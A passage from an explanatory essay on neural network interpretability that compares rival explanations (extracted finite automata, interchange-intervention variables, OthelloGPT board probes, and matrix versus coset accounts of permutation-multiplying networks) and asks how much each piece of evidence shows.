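and then the dot is back at 10° and the pattern repeats. Kolen calls each run of r's followed by a run of l's a sentence. Because the dot spends equal time on each side, the two runs differ in length by at most one. A wheel with a fixed speed produces at most three different sentences, and this one produces exactly three.

Slower wheels produce longer sentences. Kolen pools the sentences from wheels of many speeds into one language, which contains runs of every length. No finite-state machine can recognize this language, because the machine would have to keep count of the r's, and there is no limit to their number. A finite-state machine with a stack can recognize it by adding an item for each r and removing one for each l, so the language is context-free.

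Now suppose we divide the circle into three regions, r, c and l. The pooled sentences have three runs whose lengths differ by at most one. One stack is no longer enough, since checking the c's against the r's uses up the items needed to check the l's. The language is now context-sensitive, and recognizing it requires a more powerful memory than a single stack. The wheels haven't changed, and Kolen concludes that the researcher's way of observing them determines how complex they seem.

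Each of these languages pools sentences from wheels turning at every speed, which weakens the example. One wheel at one speed gives at most three sentences with two regions and at most seven with three. A finite-state machine can recognize any finite set of sentences, so for a single wheel the extra region changes the size of the machine but not its kind. A different kind of machine is needed only when one description has to cover every speed. Kolen defends the pooling by comparing it to the way we infer a natural language from many speakers, but someone explaining a trained network has a single device with fixed weights.

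On the wheel, the regions determine which symbols we write down, so changing them changes the output that the machine has to reproduce. But dividing up a network's hidden space differently doesn't change the network's outputs, so the person extracting a machine can check the regions against those outputs.

### The smallest machine for a language

Kolen states the rule that makes such a check possible. In automata theory, two states are the same if and only if they lead to the same outputs on every possible future input, regardless of how close their vectors lie in activation space. For a regular language, merging all the states that are the same in this sense leaves the smallest machine that recognizes it. Merrill and Tsilivis (2022) point out in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging* that this machine is unique except for the names of its states.

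Suppose a recurrent network counts the 1s it has read, starts again from 0 after 11, and outputs whether the count is even. A machine with twelve states describes it exactly. So do a four-state machine that keeps the count's remainder after division by 4 and a six-state machine that keeps its remainder after division by 6. These last two machines cross-cut, for the same reason as the remainders in the adder, but all three reduce to the machine with the states "even" and "odd".

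van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, found the same redundancy in a network trained on this task. They trained 100 recurrent units on every string of up to ten symbols and extracted a machine at each stage of training. At first the machine grew into a tree with a separate state for each string. Later, state vectors began to coincide, and the machine became finite. At that point the network also gave correct answers on strings far longer than any in its training data. Of the 103,460 pairs of vectors that merged, every pair agreed on all future outputs. But many pairs that agreed never merged, so the final machine had far more than two states. Standard minimization reduced it to "even" and "odd".

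The smallest machine is unique, but it depends only on which strings the network accepts. A network that counts to twelve and one that stores a single even-or-odd bit have the same smallest machine, although they work differently inside. If we want to know how the network keeps track, we need one of the larger machines, and the rule doesn't determine which. The rule also depends on all future inputs, which no one can test in full.

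### Drawing regions from behavior

Omlin and Giles (1996) fixed their regions in advance by dividing every dimension of the state space into equal intervals. This works for a network with eight hidden units, but one with 50 has 2⁵⁰ regions even with only two intervals per dimension. When Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) tried this method on their networks in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, it had not produced a complete machine after 1,000 seconds, and the partial machines often had more than 60,000 states.

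Their own method starts with one region that covers the whole space. An algorithm called L* runs the network on particular strings and builds the smallest machine that fits the outputs. The method then compares this machine with the one given by the current regions. When the two disagree on a string, the network's output on that string shows which is wrong. If the L* machine is wrong, L* gets the string as a counterexample. If the regions are wrong, one of them must contain two vectors that lead to different outputs, and the method splits that region. Except for the first split, which is deliberately larger, each split adds one region in response to a specific string.

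On networks trained on Tomita's seven languages, Weiss and colleagues recovered the correct machine in under two seconds each. The method also showed that a network with 100% accuracy on its training set for balanced parentheses accepted some unbalanced strings. No finite-state machine recognizes balanced parentheses of every depth, and each successive machine the method proposed covered one more level of nesting, up to eight. The level of detail depended on when the search ran out of time. Even when the regions and the proposed machine agree, the network may disagree with them on some strings.

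Merrill and Tsilivis instead start with a tree that has a state for every prefix of the sample strings. They merge two states if the network classifies both the same way and their vectors point in nearly the same direction, then minimize the result. This recovered the right machine for all seven languages. The researcher still has to choose how similar the vectors must be, and the order of merging may affect the outcome unless only near-identical vectors can merge. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) extends a related method, which merges only states within a set distance of each other, to inputs that are lists of numbers.

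Splitting and merging can also yield a series of machines for one network. Jacobsson, Frank and Federici, in *Automated Abstraction of Dynamic Neural Systems for Natural Language Processing*, applied both to a network with 1,000 recurrent units that predicts the next word of simple English sentences. Their first machine has a single state and gives only the overall frequencies of the predictions. The second has five states, one for each kind of predicted word, such as a noun or a plural verb. It can't connect a verb to the noun it must agree with, although the network never gets this agreement wrong on the test sentences. The third has seven states and separates some of the contexts that the five-state machine lumps together. The three machines are nested, and each revealed something about the network, but the coarser ones predict its next word only probabilistically.

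### Extraction in 2026

In *Differentiable Exact Learning*, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) trained small recurrent controllers to do arithmetic by reading, writing and moving on a grid, as a person does on squared paper. To extract a finite-state machine, they linked all state vectors within some distance of each other, treated each linked group as one state of the machine, and merged states to remove conflicting transitions. If a contradiction remained, they halved the distance and started again.

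They then proved that the extracted machines carry out the intended algorithms on inputs of any length. GPT-6 Astra wrote the proofs and the researchers checked them. To apply the result to the network, they have to assume that no further run will ever depart from the extracted machine. This assumption fails in Kolen's examples, and the evidence for it here is good but finite. In one test, a controller trained on numbers of at most three digits added two 5,000-digit numbers without a mistake in about 50 million steps.

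Transformers, the networks behind current language models, are a harder case because they have no single state vector that they update with each symbol. Abdullah X (2026), in *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, looked for states in small transformers trained on sequences from a random process with four hidden states, each of which favors certain symbols. He grouped one layer's activations into four clusters, so he supplied the correct number of states in advance. He then measured the mismatch between the cluster transitions and the true ones, with 0 meaning a perfect fit.

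| How clearly symbols reveal the state | Trained network | Untrained network | Random states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly | 0.114 | 0.120 | 0.359 |
| Moderately | 0.221 | 0.271 | 0.359 |
| Barely | 0.360 | 0.350 | 0.359 |

When the symbols reveal the state clearly, the machine extracted from an untrained network is almost as good as one from a trained network, so a good fit is not evidence that training created the states. In the moderate case, training does help, and swapping activations supports the four clusters, because replacing an activation with one from another cluster changes the output much more than replacing it with one from the same cluster. In the hardest case, the machine is no better than chance, although every network predicts nearly as well as possible. An ideal predictor there would keep a probability for each of the four hidden states, and these probabilities vary continuously.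 Four clusters can therefore be the right number for the process that produced the data but a poor description of the network that predicts it.

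## What do experiments find when rival variables are tested on one network?

The toy adder with three hidden units fits every grouping of its numbers because it keeps them apart until the last step. A trained network may combine some of them earlier, so some groupings should fail in some layers. Pîslar and colleagues looked for such failures in GPT-2 small, a twelve-layer language model. They trained it on prompts of the form "X+Y+Z=", with numbers from 1 to 10 (1,000 possible sums), until it solved the task perfectly.

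### Seven candidate variables for one adder

Pîslar and colleagues wrote down seven algorithms, each with one hidden variable: X, Y, Z, X+Y, Y+Z, X+Z or X+Y+Z. For each algorithm and each layer, they used distributed alignment search (DAS) to look for a subspace of the activations that plays the same role as the variable. A layer has 768 activations for each of six tokens (the pieces of text the network reads), or 4,608 in all. They tried subspaces of 64, 128 and 256 dimensions, and the size made little difference.

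Up to layer 4, X, Y and Z can each be swapped separately, so the network has not yet added them. At layer 11, only the whole sum fits. In between, the scores change gradually. X+Y and Z fit better than the other variables, probably because GPT-2 reads from left to right, so it can use X when it processes Y, but not Z. Yet no partial sum fits fully in these layers, so "add the first two numbers, then the third" is only a partly correct description of the network.

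The whole sum fits perfectly in every layer, including those where the network hasn't added anything. This is the trivial model again, and the fit shows only that 256 dimensions can hold all the information the answer depends on.

### Reading a score of 70%

Suppose 70% of the swaps for X+Y come out as the algorithm predicts. Pîslar and colleagues ask whether this explanation is mostly right or completely misleading. The score is an average over pairs of inputs, so a variable that works perfectly on some inputs and fails on the rest can get the same score as one that works fairly often on all of them.

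The score also depends on the task. In the adding task, a swap that has no effect agrees with the X+Y algorithm only when the base and the source happen to have the same X+Y, which is about 7% of the time, so a score of 70% is far above that level. On tasks with only two possible answers, swaps with no effect can score 70% or more.

Earlier work by Geiger and others looked for the largest set of inputs on which an algorithm fits without exception. Pîslar and colleagues found this too rigid, because a single failed swap counts as a total failure. Instead, they combine several algorithms into one that uses different variables for different inputs. Their example divides the inputs by the size of X:

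```
X from 1 to 3:    P = X + Y        output = P + Z
X from 4 to 6:    Q = Y + Z        output = X + Q
X from 7 to 10:   S = X + Y + Z    output = S
```

On (2, 3, 4), this algorithm computes P = 5 and then 9, and leaves Q and S empty. On (5, 1, 9), it computes Q = 10 and then 15.

The faithfulness of such a combination is its interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), and its strength is the share of inputs it assigns to something other than the trivial model, which is 60% in the example. Assigning every input to the trivial model gives perfect faithfulness and zero strength, and switching them all to X+Y raises strength to 100% but lowers faithfulness. Researchers can therefore fix the faithfulness they want and look for the strongest explanation that reaches it.

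To find the groups, Pîslar and colleagues ran the swaps for every pair of inputs in both directions. For each variable, a pair scores 1 if both swaps succeed, 0.5 if one does and 0 if neither does. The procedure builds a group for each variable by starting with the inputs that have the best overall scores and adding others until the group's average would fall below the chosen level. It assigns the largest group to its variable, repeats on the remaining inputs, and assigns whatever is left to the trivial model.

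At layer 7, combinations of variables explained more inputs than single variables when the required faithfulness was between 90% and 100%. For example, Z combined with Y+Z explained more inputs than either did alone, and the combination of all the candidates explained the most. When the requirement was 80%, the differences disappeared.

Pîslar and colleagues conclude that a layer represents different quantities for different inputs. Their grouping of inputs is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the procedure assigns each input to one variable even when several fit. In the toy adder, X and X+Y both fit every input, and a procedure that had to choose between them would still divide the inputs. The score also covers only swaps between inputs in the same group. Swapping Q from (5, 1, 9) into (2, 3, 4) is undefined, because the combined algorithm has no Q for (2, 3, 4).

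### Two ways to evaluate a logical formula

Pîslar and colleagues repeated the experiment on formulas such as "not (not X and Y)". Each formula has two truth values, X and Y, joined by "and" or "or". A "not" may appear before X, before Y and before the whole bracket, in any combination, which makes 64 inputs. One algorithm works from the inside out. It computes "not X", combines the result with Y, and negates the outcome. The other uses De Morgan's laws to move the outer "not" inward, which turns the formula into "X or not Y", and evaluates that.

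Each algorithm computes a hidden variable that the other doesn't. The inside-out algorithm computes the value of the bracket before the outer "not", and the De Morgan algorithm computes the value of X after both negations.

At layer 10, no single variable explained more than about half the inputs with 100% faithfulness. Combining X with its value after the inner "not" explained 75%. Combining the operator in front of X (a "not" or nothing) with the value of X after both negations explained 88%.

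The first two figures are weaker evidence than they appear. According to the algorithm, swapping the "not" before X between any two of the 32 inputs that have it changes nothing, so a subspace with no effect on the network would fit all 32 perfectly. Half of the remaining 32 inputs share the same value of a second variable, which brings the total to 48 of 64, or 75%. A subspace with no effect can't reach 88% this way, so that result is better evidence that the variables are real. At 80% faithfulness, every candidate explains all 64 inputs, but for most of these variables a swap with no effect already scores 75%. The adding task is much less exposed to this problem, because only 100 of its 1,000 inputs share a given value of X.

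### A partial fit can point to a missing variable

Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, use similar groups to find out what an algorithm lacks. They trained GPT-2 small on another logical task, with 99.7% accuracy on new examples. The prompt contains three comparisons between tokens, and the answer is

```
answer = (o1 and o2) or o3
```

Li and colleagues deliberately began with an algorithm whose only variable was the answer. DAS found a nearly perfect fit for it at the end of the prompt, as expected, but also one of about 78% at an earlier token in layer 7. When they grouped the inputs by which swaps succeeded, they found one group in which "o1 and o2" was almost always false and another in which it was almost always true. Swaps worked within each group but often failed between groups.

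A subspace that holds only o3 would produce this pattern. When "o1 and o2" is false, the answer equals o3, so swapping o3 is the same as swapping the answer. When "o1 and o2" is true, the answer is true regardless of o3, so swaps within that group almost never fail. Swaps between the groups fail whenever the source's o3 is false. If each comparison is true half the time, "o1 and o2" is true for a quarter of the inputs, and such a subspace would score 1 − ½ × 2 × ¼ × ¾, or about 81%, close to the 78% that Li and colleagues measured.

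The answer is a coarse-graining of the pair "o1 and o2" and o3, so the original algorithm was too coarse for layer 7. Li and colleagues added "o1 and o2" as a variable and repeated the procedure, which then revealed o1 as a separate variable at an earlier point in the network. They also trained classifiers to predict which group a new input belongs to, to check that the groups reflect a real difference between inputs. The original algorithm got a partial score because it merged two variables that the network still kept separate, which is a reason to look at the failed swaps before rejecting an algorithm.

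### Checking a price against two bounds

Wu, Geiger and colleagues had already compared rival algorithms on a much larger network in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023). They studied Alpaca, an early instruction-following language model with 7 billion parameters. The prompt asked Alpaca to say "yes" only if an item cost between two given amounts, and the model was right 85% of the time. The researchers proposed four algorithms that solve the task and searched for each algorithm's variables with a version of DAS that also learns how many dimensions each variable needs.

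One swap shows how the algorithms differ. The base question is whether $1.50 lies between $2.50 and $7.50, and the source question is whether $9.50 lies between $3.50 and $8.50. The correct answer to both is "no".

| Algorithm | Hidden variables | Prediction after the swap | Best IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left Boundary | Is the price above the lower bound? | Yes | 0.90 | About 0.50 |
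| Left and Right Boundary | Is it above the lower bound? Is it below the upper bound? | Yes, if we swap the lower check | 0.86 | About 0.50 |
| Mid-point Distance | Midpoint of the two bounds | No | 0.70 | About 0.60 |
| Bracket Identity | The two bounds as a pair | No | 0.72 | About 0.60 |

The source's price is above its lower bound. Swapping this fact into the base makes the base's price of $1.50 count as high enough, and because $1.50 is already below the upper bound of $7.50, it now counts as in range. Swapping the midpoint instead moves the center of the base's range from $5.00 to $6.00, and $1.50 is still too far from it. Swapping both bounds also leaves $1.50 out of range.

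Wu and colleagues concluded that Alpaca checks the bounds. The fit survived several changes to the prompt. When they learned the subspace on the range $5.49 to $8.49 and tested it on $2.51 to $5.51, the IIA was 0.95, as high as Alpaca's accuracy on that range. It was 0.83 when they asked for "True" and "False" instead of "Yes" and "No". They also applied the method to an untrained network of the same size, which can't do the task. There it found alignments that scored up to 0.69, but they fell to zero on the changed prompts. So the 0.70 and 0.72 in the table are hardly better than the search can achieve by chance. (A later section discusses such spurious alignments.)

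The two successful algorithms are nested, because Left and Right Boundary becomes Left Boundary if we drop the check on the upper bound and let the output rule compare the price with that bound directly. An exact fit for Left and Right Boundary would therefore guarantee an exact fit for Left Boundary, so Left Boundary's higher score (0.90 versus 0.86) doesn't favor the idea that Alpaca checks only one bound. Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to the greater difficulty of aligning two variables at once.

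Neither Mid-point Distance nor Bracket Identity refines the other, but they have a simple common refinement with two variables, the midpoint and half the width of the range. Merging these variables gives Bracket Identity, and dropping the half-width gives Mid-point Distance.

Even Bracket Identity isn't necessarily a rival to the boundary checks. A network could first store the two bounds and later compare the price with each. From this algorithm, Bracket Identity keeps only the stored bounds as intermediate variables, and Left and Right Boundary keeps only the comparisons. Wu and colleagues searched the tokens from the price onward, with the token just before it as a control, although the bounds come earlier in the prompt. The low score for Bracket Identity is evidence against a stored pair of bounds at those tokens, but the pair could still exist elsewhere. Wu and colleagues warn that a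 failed search doesn't prove that a structure is absent. In their view, a perfect IIA would establish a correct causal structure, "though perhaps not the only correct abstraction".

### Black and white, or mine and yours

In the price task, the rivals differed in which intermediate results they kept. In work on the board game Othello, researchers replaced one variable with another that carried the same amount of information, and a representation that had looked complicated became simple.

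Othello players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A move traps some of the opponent's discs between two of the player's, and the trapped discs change color. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2022) trained OthelloGPT, a network with eight layers, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network saw only lists of moves such as "D3, E3" and learned to predict legal next moves. To find out whether it kept track of the board, they trained probes to read from its activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes, which take weighted sums of activations, failed, but probes with a hidden layer succeeded. They concluded that the network represents the board non-linearly.

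Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, trained linear probes on the same network with the labels "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white", where "mine" means the color of the player about to move. The table gives the percentage of squares that each probe labels correctly at four of the eight depths they tested.

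| Probe and labels | 1st depth | 2nd depth | 4th depth | 7th depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: black, white, empty | 62.2 | 74.8 | 75.0 | 74.8 |
| Non-linear: black, white, empty | 63.4 | 88.6 | 96.3 | 98.7 |
| Linear: mine, yours, empty | 90.9 | 94.8 | 98.3 | 99.6 |

*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports almost the same figures, about 75% for black and white and up to 99.5% for mine and yours.

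A little algebra explains the difference. For a disc on the board, write

```
owner = +1 if it belongs to the player about to move, −1 if not
turn  = +1 if Black is about to move, −1 if White is
color = owner × turn        (+1 is black, −1 is white)
```

If a network stores "owner" along one direction and "turn" along another, no weighted sum of the two gives the color. The two cases that make a disc black, (+1, +1) and (−1, −1), add up to (0, 0), and so do the two cases that make it white. Any weighted sum therefore has the same average over black and white cases, so it can't be high for one color and low for the other. A linear probe can still reach about 75% accuracy by separating empty squares from occupied ones and guessing the color. A non-linear probe can learn to multiply the two values.

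Replacing "color" with "owner" changes the variable but keeps the same information about the board, because anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert one into the other. Each earlier conclusion was correct about its own variable. Nanda and colleagues write that their result adds to the earlier one without contradicting it.

Interventions didn't separate the two descriptions either. Nanda and colleagues took 1,000 positions, changed the network's activations as if one disc had the other color, and counted the errors in its predicted legal moves for the altered board. Without an intervention, the network averaged 2.72 errors. Adding a "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations reduced this to 0.10, and the earlier method, which adjusted the activations step by step using the non-linear probe, reduced it to 0.12. The similar results make sense because, at any given turn, changing a disc's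 color also changes its owner. The two descriptions would make different predictions only if we copied the activations for a square from a position where Black is to move into one where White is. If those activations hold the owner, a black disc in the first position would become a white disc in the second.

There is some evidence that "owner" is also the variable the network computes with. Nanda and colleagues found attention heads (the parts that copy information between tokens) that attend only to the current player's moves or only to the opponent's. Whether a move is legal depends only on which discs belong to the current player and which to the opponent, not on their absolute colors. They describe the original choice of labels as "projecting our preconceptions". But they also doubt that any variable is natural in itself. If a neuron in a physics model held the square of a distance, we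 could call it a non-linear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance, which appears in Newton's law of gravity.

Later studies have kept the "mine" and "yours" labels. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) cites the same finding for chess, where linear probes worked for mine and yours but not for black and white. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) tested whether the network holds a second copy of the board. Its linear probe labeled 99.4% of squares correctly. After the researchers removed the probe's directions from the activations and trained a new probe, accuracy fell to 33%, no better than guessing among three labels. They take this as confirmation that the representation is unique. The result rules out a second linear copy, but it doesn't show whether the network's variable is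 "owner" or "color", because removing the owner of a disc also removes the information needed to compute its color.

Treating the board as 64 separate squares is also a choice of variables. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) keeps the labels "mine" and "yours" but argues that using a separate probe for each square ignores the distinction between squares and colors. A description that pairs each square with an owner has more structure than a list of 64 unrelated variables, although both describe the same board.

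Some differences between explanations of OthelloGPT don't come from the choice of variables. From about the middle of the game, the network sometimes computes the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where probes can read the full board. Nanda and colleagues suspect that it has simpler mechanisms for nearly full boards, alongside the one that uses the board state. If so, those mechanisms are additional parts of the network, and changing the variables would not merge them with the one that uses the board state.

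### Listing every algorithm for a tiny network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, searched exhaustively instead of testing a handful of candidates, using tiny networks trained on XOR (true if exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is true). One network with two hidden layers of three neurons contained 85 circuits that compute XOR on their own. These had 45,543 interpretations as logic gates, most of which Méloux and colleagues consider incompatible. There are many circuits because the network can do without many of its parts, whereas a single circuit has many interpretations because people can describe it in different ways. In a similar network, one circuit has 24 interpretations. Some of them differ only in the gate's output for a combination of values that no input produces. Others place the cut-off between 0 and 1 for the same neuron at 0.777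 or at 0.987, and so differ in which activations they merge. Méloux and colleagues also tested 56 formulas for XOR on this network, and four of them fitted with an IIA of 100%. Two of the four, "(A or B) and not (A and B)" and "not ((A and B) or not (A or B))", use the same neurons and differ only in which activations count as true. The other two have more variables only because they add a step that repeats an earlier result without changing the answer. Each of the two shorter formulas also fits in two places because of redundancy in the network, where two neurons do the same job.

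## Why have the same arithmetic networks been given different algorithms?

Méloux and colleagues came up with every rival explanation of their XOR network themselves. For arithmetic, separate teams have published different algorithms for the same kind of network. Some of their disagreements are only about the choice of variables, while others come from claims that were wrong or incomplete. A third team distinguished between the two kinds of disagreement.

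### Networks that multiply permutations

A permutation of five objects is a rule for rearranging them among five places. There are 120 permutations. Applying one after another gives a permutation called their product. The product ab applies b first and then a, and it usually differs from ba. One permutation leaves every object where it is, and every permutation has an inverse that undoes it. A set with a product that behaves like this is called a group, and this one is called S5.

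The networks take two permutations, a and b, and score each of the 120 candidates c for their product. The candidate with the highest score is the answer. There are 14,400 input pairs. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) describes a setup that uses a random 40% of the pairs for training and the remaining 8,640 for testing.

The network has a single hidden layer. Each hidden neuron adds a number that depends only on a to a number that depends only on b, and then applies ReLU:

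```
neuron(a, b) = ReLU( left(a) + right(b) )

score(c) = bias(c) + sum over all neurons of  out(c) × neuron(a, b)
```

Three lists of 120 numbers, one each for left, right and out, therefore describe a neuron completely. Even so, papers have explained this small network with different algorithms.

### Permutations as matrices

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed an algorithm that uses representations. A representation assigns a matrix to each element of a group so that the matrix for ab is the matrix for a times the matrix for b. The simplest useful one for S5 assigns to each permutation a the 5 × 5 matrix P(a), with a 1 in row i and column j if a moves the object in place j to place i, and 0 elsewhere. These matrices never change a vector with five equal entries. Splitting off that direction leaves 4 × 4 matrices, which form the standard representation.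 This representation is irreducible, meaning it can't be split further. S5 has seven irreducible representations, including the standard one and the sign, a single number that is +1 for permutations made of an even number of swaps and −1 for the rest.

If ρ stands for a representation, the algorithm is

```
1. look up the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b)
2. multiply them to get ρ(ab)
3. score(c) = trace( ρ(ab) × ρ(inverse of c) )
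```

The trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. It is largest when the matrix is the identity, which happens when c = ab. The 5 × 5 matrices have a 1 on the diagonal for each object that stays in place, so their trace is the number of objects that ab and c move to the same place. The right answer scores 5 and no wrong answer scores more than 3, since two permutations that agree on four objects also agree on the fifth. In the standard representation every score is lower by 1.

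Chughtai and colleagues found that in one network with 128 hidden neurons, 119 used the standard representation, seven used the sign representation, and two never fired. The left and right weights lay almost entirely in these two representations. The traces from the two representations accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the output scores, and the loss (a measure of error) fell by 70% when they discarded the remaining variation.

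One component of the hidden activations depended on ρ(ab) and made up only about 11% of the variation in the standard neurons. When the researchers removed it, the loss rose from about 0.000002 to 7.55, worse than random guessing. Removing the components that depend only on ρ(a) or only on ρ(b) changed nothing. After changing basis, they could read the matrices ρ(ab) off the activations almost exactly. They found the same pattern in networks trained on six other groups, although the representations varied between training runs.

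### Permutations sorted into cosets

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) recreated the setup in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and found a different algorithm, which relies on subgroups. A subgroup is a subset that is itself a group, such as the 24 permutations that leave the object in place 5 where it is. Multiplying all the members of a subgroup by one fixed permutation gives a coset, and the cosets divide the whole group into equal parts. Here there are five cosets of 24 permutations, one for each place to which the object in place 5 can move.

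Stander and colleagues illustrate the algorithm with a neuron that tests whether ab moves the object in place 5 to place 1. Suppose b moves that object to place m, and a moves the object in place k to place 1. Then the answer is yes exactly when m = k. The neuron uses these values:

| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| left(a), by the value of k | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| right(b), by the value of m | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

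The two values add up to 2(m − k), which is 0 when m = k. If b moves the object in place 5 to place 4, and a moves the object in place 2 to place 1, the sum is 2 + 2 = 4 and the neuron fires. ReLU sets negative sums to 0, so a second neuron with the signs reversed fires when m is smaller than k. If either neuron fires, ab can't move the object in place 5 to place 1, and the output weights raise the score of every candidate that also doesn't.

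Now suppose the network has such a pair of neurons for each of the 25 combinations of starting place and final place. The correct answer gets a boost from every pair that fires. A wrong candidate moves at least one object to the wrong place, and the pair that tests for that move fires without boosting that candidate, so the correct answer gets the largest total boost.

Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on S5 and 100 on S6, the groups of permutations of five and six objects. For each neuron, they searched all the subgroups for the one whose cosets best fit the neuron's values. Over 99.2% of the neurons fitted some subgroup to some degree, and the values of most of these barely varied within a coset. Deleting the neurons that fitted no subgroup left 126 of the 128 S5 networks as accurate as before, and the accuracy of the other two dropped to 99% and 98%.

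### The argument between the two accounts

According to Stander and colleagues, most of the evidence for the matrix algorithm fits a coset algorithm equally well. They say the output scores match the traces because the network counts the cosets that ab and c share. In the example with five places, this count is the number of objects that ab and c move to the same place, which is also the trace. The two accounts therefore predict the same scores, so the scores can't distinguish them.

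Stander and colleagues also listed findings that they thought only cosets could explain. The matrix algorithm gives no reason for a neuron to be constant on cosets. Neurons tied to the same coset had similar output weights, with an average correlation of 81.4%, but the correlation vanished for neurons whose subgroups were only of the same type, such as the permutations that fix place 1 and those that fix place 2. Sorting neurons by subgroup gave different groups from sorting them by representation. For instance, neurons for one subgroup of ten permutations used one representation in some networks and a different one in others. Apart from the sign, they found no matrices in the weights and no evidence of matrix multiplication.

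Whether the network contains matrices depends partly on how one looks for them. The entry of P(ab) in row 1 and column 5 is 1 if ab moves the object in place 5 to place 1, and 0 otherwise. The pair of neurons above tests this same condition. The 25 yes-or-no answers about cosets are therefore the 25 entries of P(ab), and the standard representation is the same matrix without its constant part, written in a different basis. For these cosets, the coset variables and the matrix are two ways of describing the same information.

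The algorithms differ in how the hidden layer gets these answers. Matrix multiplication would compute each entry of P(ab) as a sum of five products. A coset neuron subtracts one number from another, and the answer is yes if the result is 0.

### A description that contains both

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, a third team (Wilson Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) trained 100 networks on S5. In every network, each neuron both used a single irreducible representation and was constant on cosets.

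Using a single representation doesn't imply being constant on cosets, or vice versa. The trace of the standard representation uses a single representation, but it isn't constant on the cosets of any subgroup with more than one member, because only the identity gives its largest value. The function that is 1 if a permutation moves the object in place 5 to place 1, and 0 otherwise, is constant on cosets but mixes the standard representation with a constant part. Stander and colleagues argued that neurons use particular representations because they use cosets, but Wu and colleagues point out that this doesn't explain why the constant part is missing.

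Their own description starts with five evenly spaced vectors u1 to u5 in four-dimensional space, one for each place. The standard representation permutes them, so if a moves the object in place j to place i, then ρ(a) turns uj into ui. Wu and colleagues call such a collection of vectors a ρ-set. There is a neuron for each pair (i, j), and all of the neurons share another vector v:

```
left(a)  =   ui · ρ(a) v
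right(b) = − v · ρ(b) uj
out(c)   = − ui · ρ(c) uj
```

The dot stands for multiplying two vectors entry by entry and adding the products. If v_k is the dot product of v with u_k, then left(a) simplifies to v_k, where a moves the object in place k to place i. The formula for right(b) simplifies to −v_m, where b moves the object in place j to place m. So the neuron computes ReLU(v_k − v_m). With i = 1, j = 5 and the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 for v_1 to v_5, this is the neuron in the table above. The vectors u_1 to u_5 can be scaled so that out(c) is −4/5 if c moves the object in place j to place i and +1/5 otherwise, so candidates in the coset get a penalty and all the others get a small boost.

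We can add up the 25 neurons to see how the circuit finds the answer. Let π be the permutation a⁻¹cb⁻¹, where ⁻¹ marks an inverse. It leaves everything in place exactly when c = ab. The sum is

```
score(c) = 8 − sum over the five places p of ReLU( v_π(p) − v_p )
```

where π(p) is the place to which π moves the object in place p. The correct answer scores 8, because all the differences are 0. If π swaps places 1 and 2, then one difference is 2, another is −2 and the score is 6. If π reverses the order of all five, the score is −4. Because the scores depend on a, b and c only through π, the correct answer leads by the same margin on every input.

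This description also explains why the networks of Chughtai and colleagues learned one four-dimensional irreducible representation of S5, the standard one, much more often than the other, which is the standard one multiplied by the sign. Wu and colleagues show that the smallest ρ-set of the second representation has ten vectors instead of five, so a full circuit needs 100 neurons instead of 25.

The ρ-set description implies both earlier observations about a neuron's weights, and any single list of weights with both properties has the ρ-set form. The description therefore refines both earlier accounts, neither of which refines the other, much as the adder with three separate numbers refines the first-two-together and last-two-together algorithms.

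### Testing the explanations

To test their explanation, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that uses it to guarantee a minimum accuracy for a network. The program builds an idealized network that follows the explanation exactly and finds the margin by which the correct answer leads. It then calculates how far the real network's scores can be from the idealized ones. If the margin is larger than this distance, the real network must give the correct answer. With a good explanation, the program should be able to guarantee high accuracy in less time than it takes to run the network on every input.

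| Method | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Run all 14,400 inputs | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| ρ-sets | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |
| Cosets alone | 0% | |

The guarantee averaged 50.4%, but it was at least 95% for 45 of the 100 networks and close to 0 for about half. Many of the failures had a visible cause, such as a v that differed between neurons or missing pairs of vectors. Wu and colleagues claim to understand only about half of their networks.

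The 0% for cosets is weaker evidence than it seems. Turning an informal explanation into a program takes judgment, and Wu and colleagues say their assumptions may have been too pessimistic. But the result confirms that the coset account leaves a lot unspecified. Many choices of left(a) and right(b) add up to 0 when ab is in the right coset, and the account doesn't specify which of them the network uses or what happens outside the coset.

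Stander and colleagues had tested their coset algorithm by altering the networks. Wu and colleagues repeated these tests on networks that add numbers modulo 53, giving the remainder when the sum is divided by 53. Since 53 is prime, the group of numbers under this addition has no subgroups except itself and the one that contains only 0, so these networks can't use the coset algorithm.

| Change to the network | Accuracy on S5 | Accuracy modulo 53 |
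|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Exchange the left and right embeddings | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of left(a) only | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse both signs | 100% | 99.69% |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |

The results go in the same direction in both cases, so they don't support cosets over other algorithms. The last change had impressed Stander and colleagues because it also reduced the loss, which the matrix algorithm doesn't predict. The ρ-set circuit does predict it, because ReLU(x) is half of x plus half of its absolute value, and the halves of x cancel when we sum over all the neurons. Using the absolute value therefore doubles what remains, which increases the correct answer's lead.

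### Where the teams were wrong

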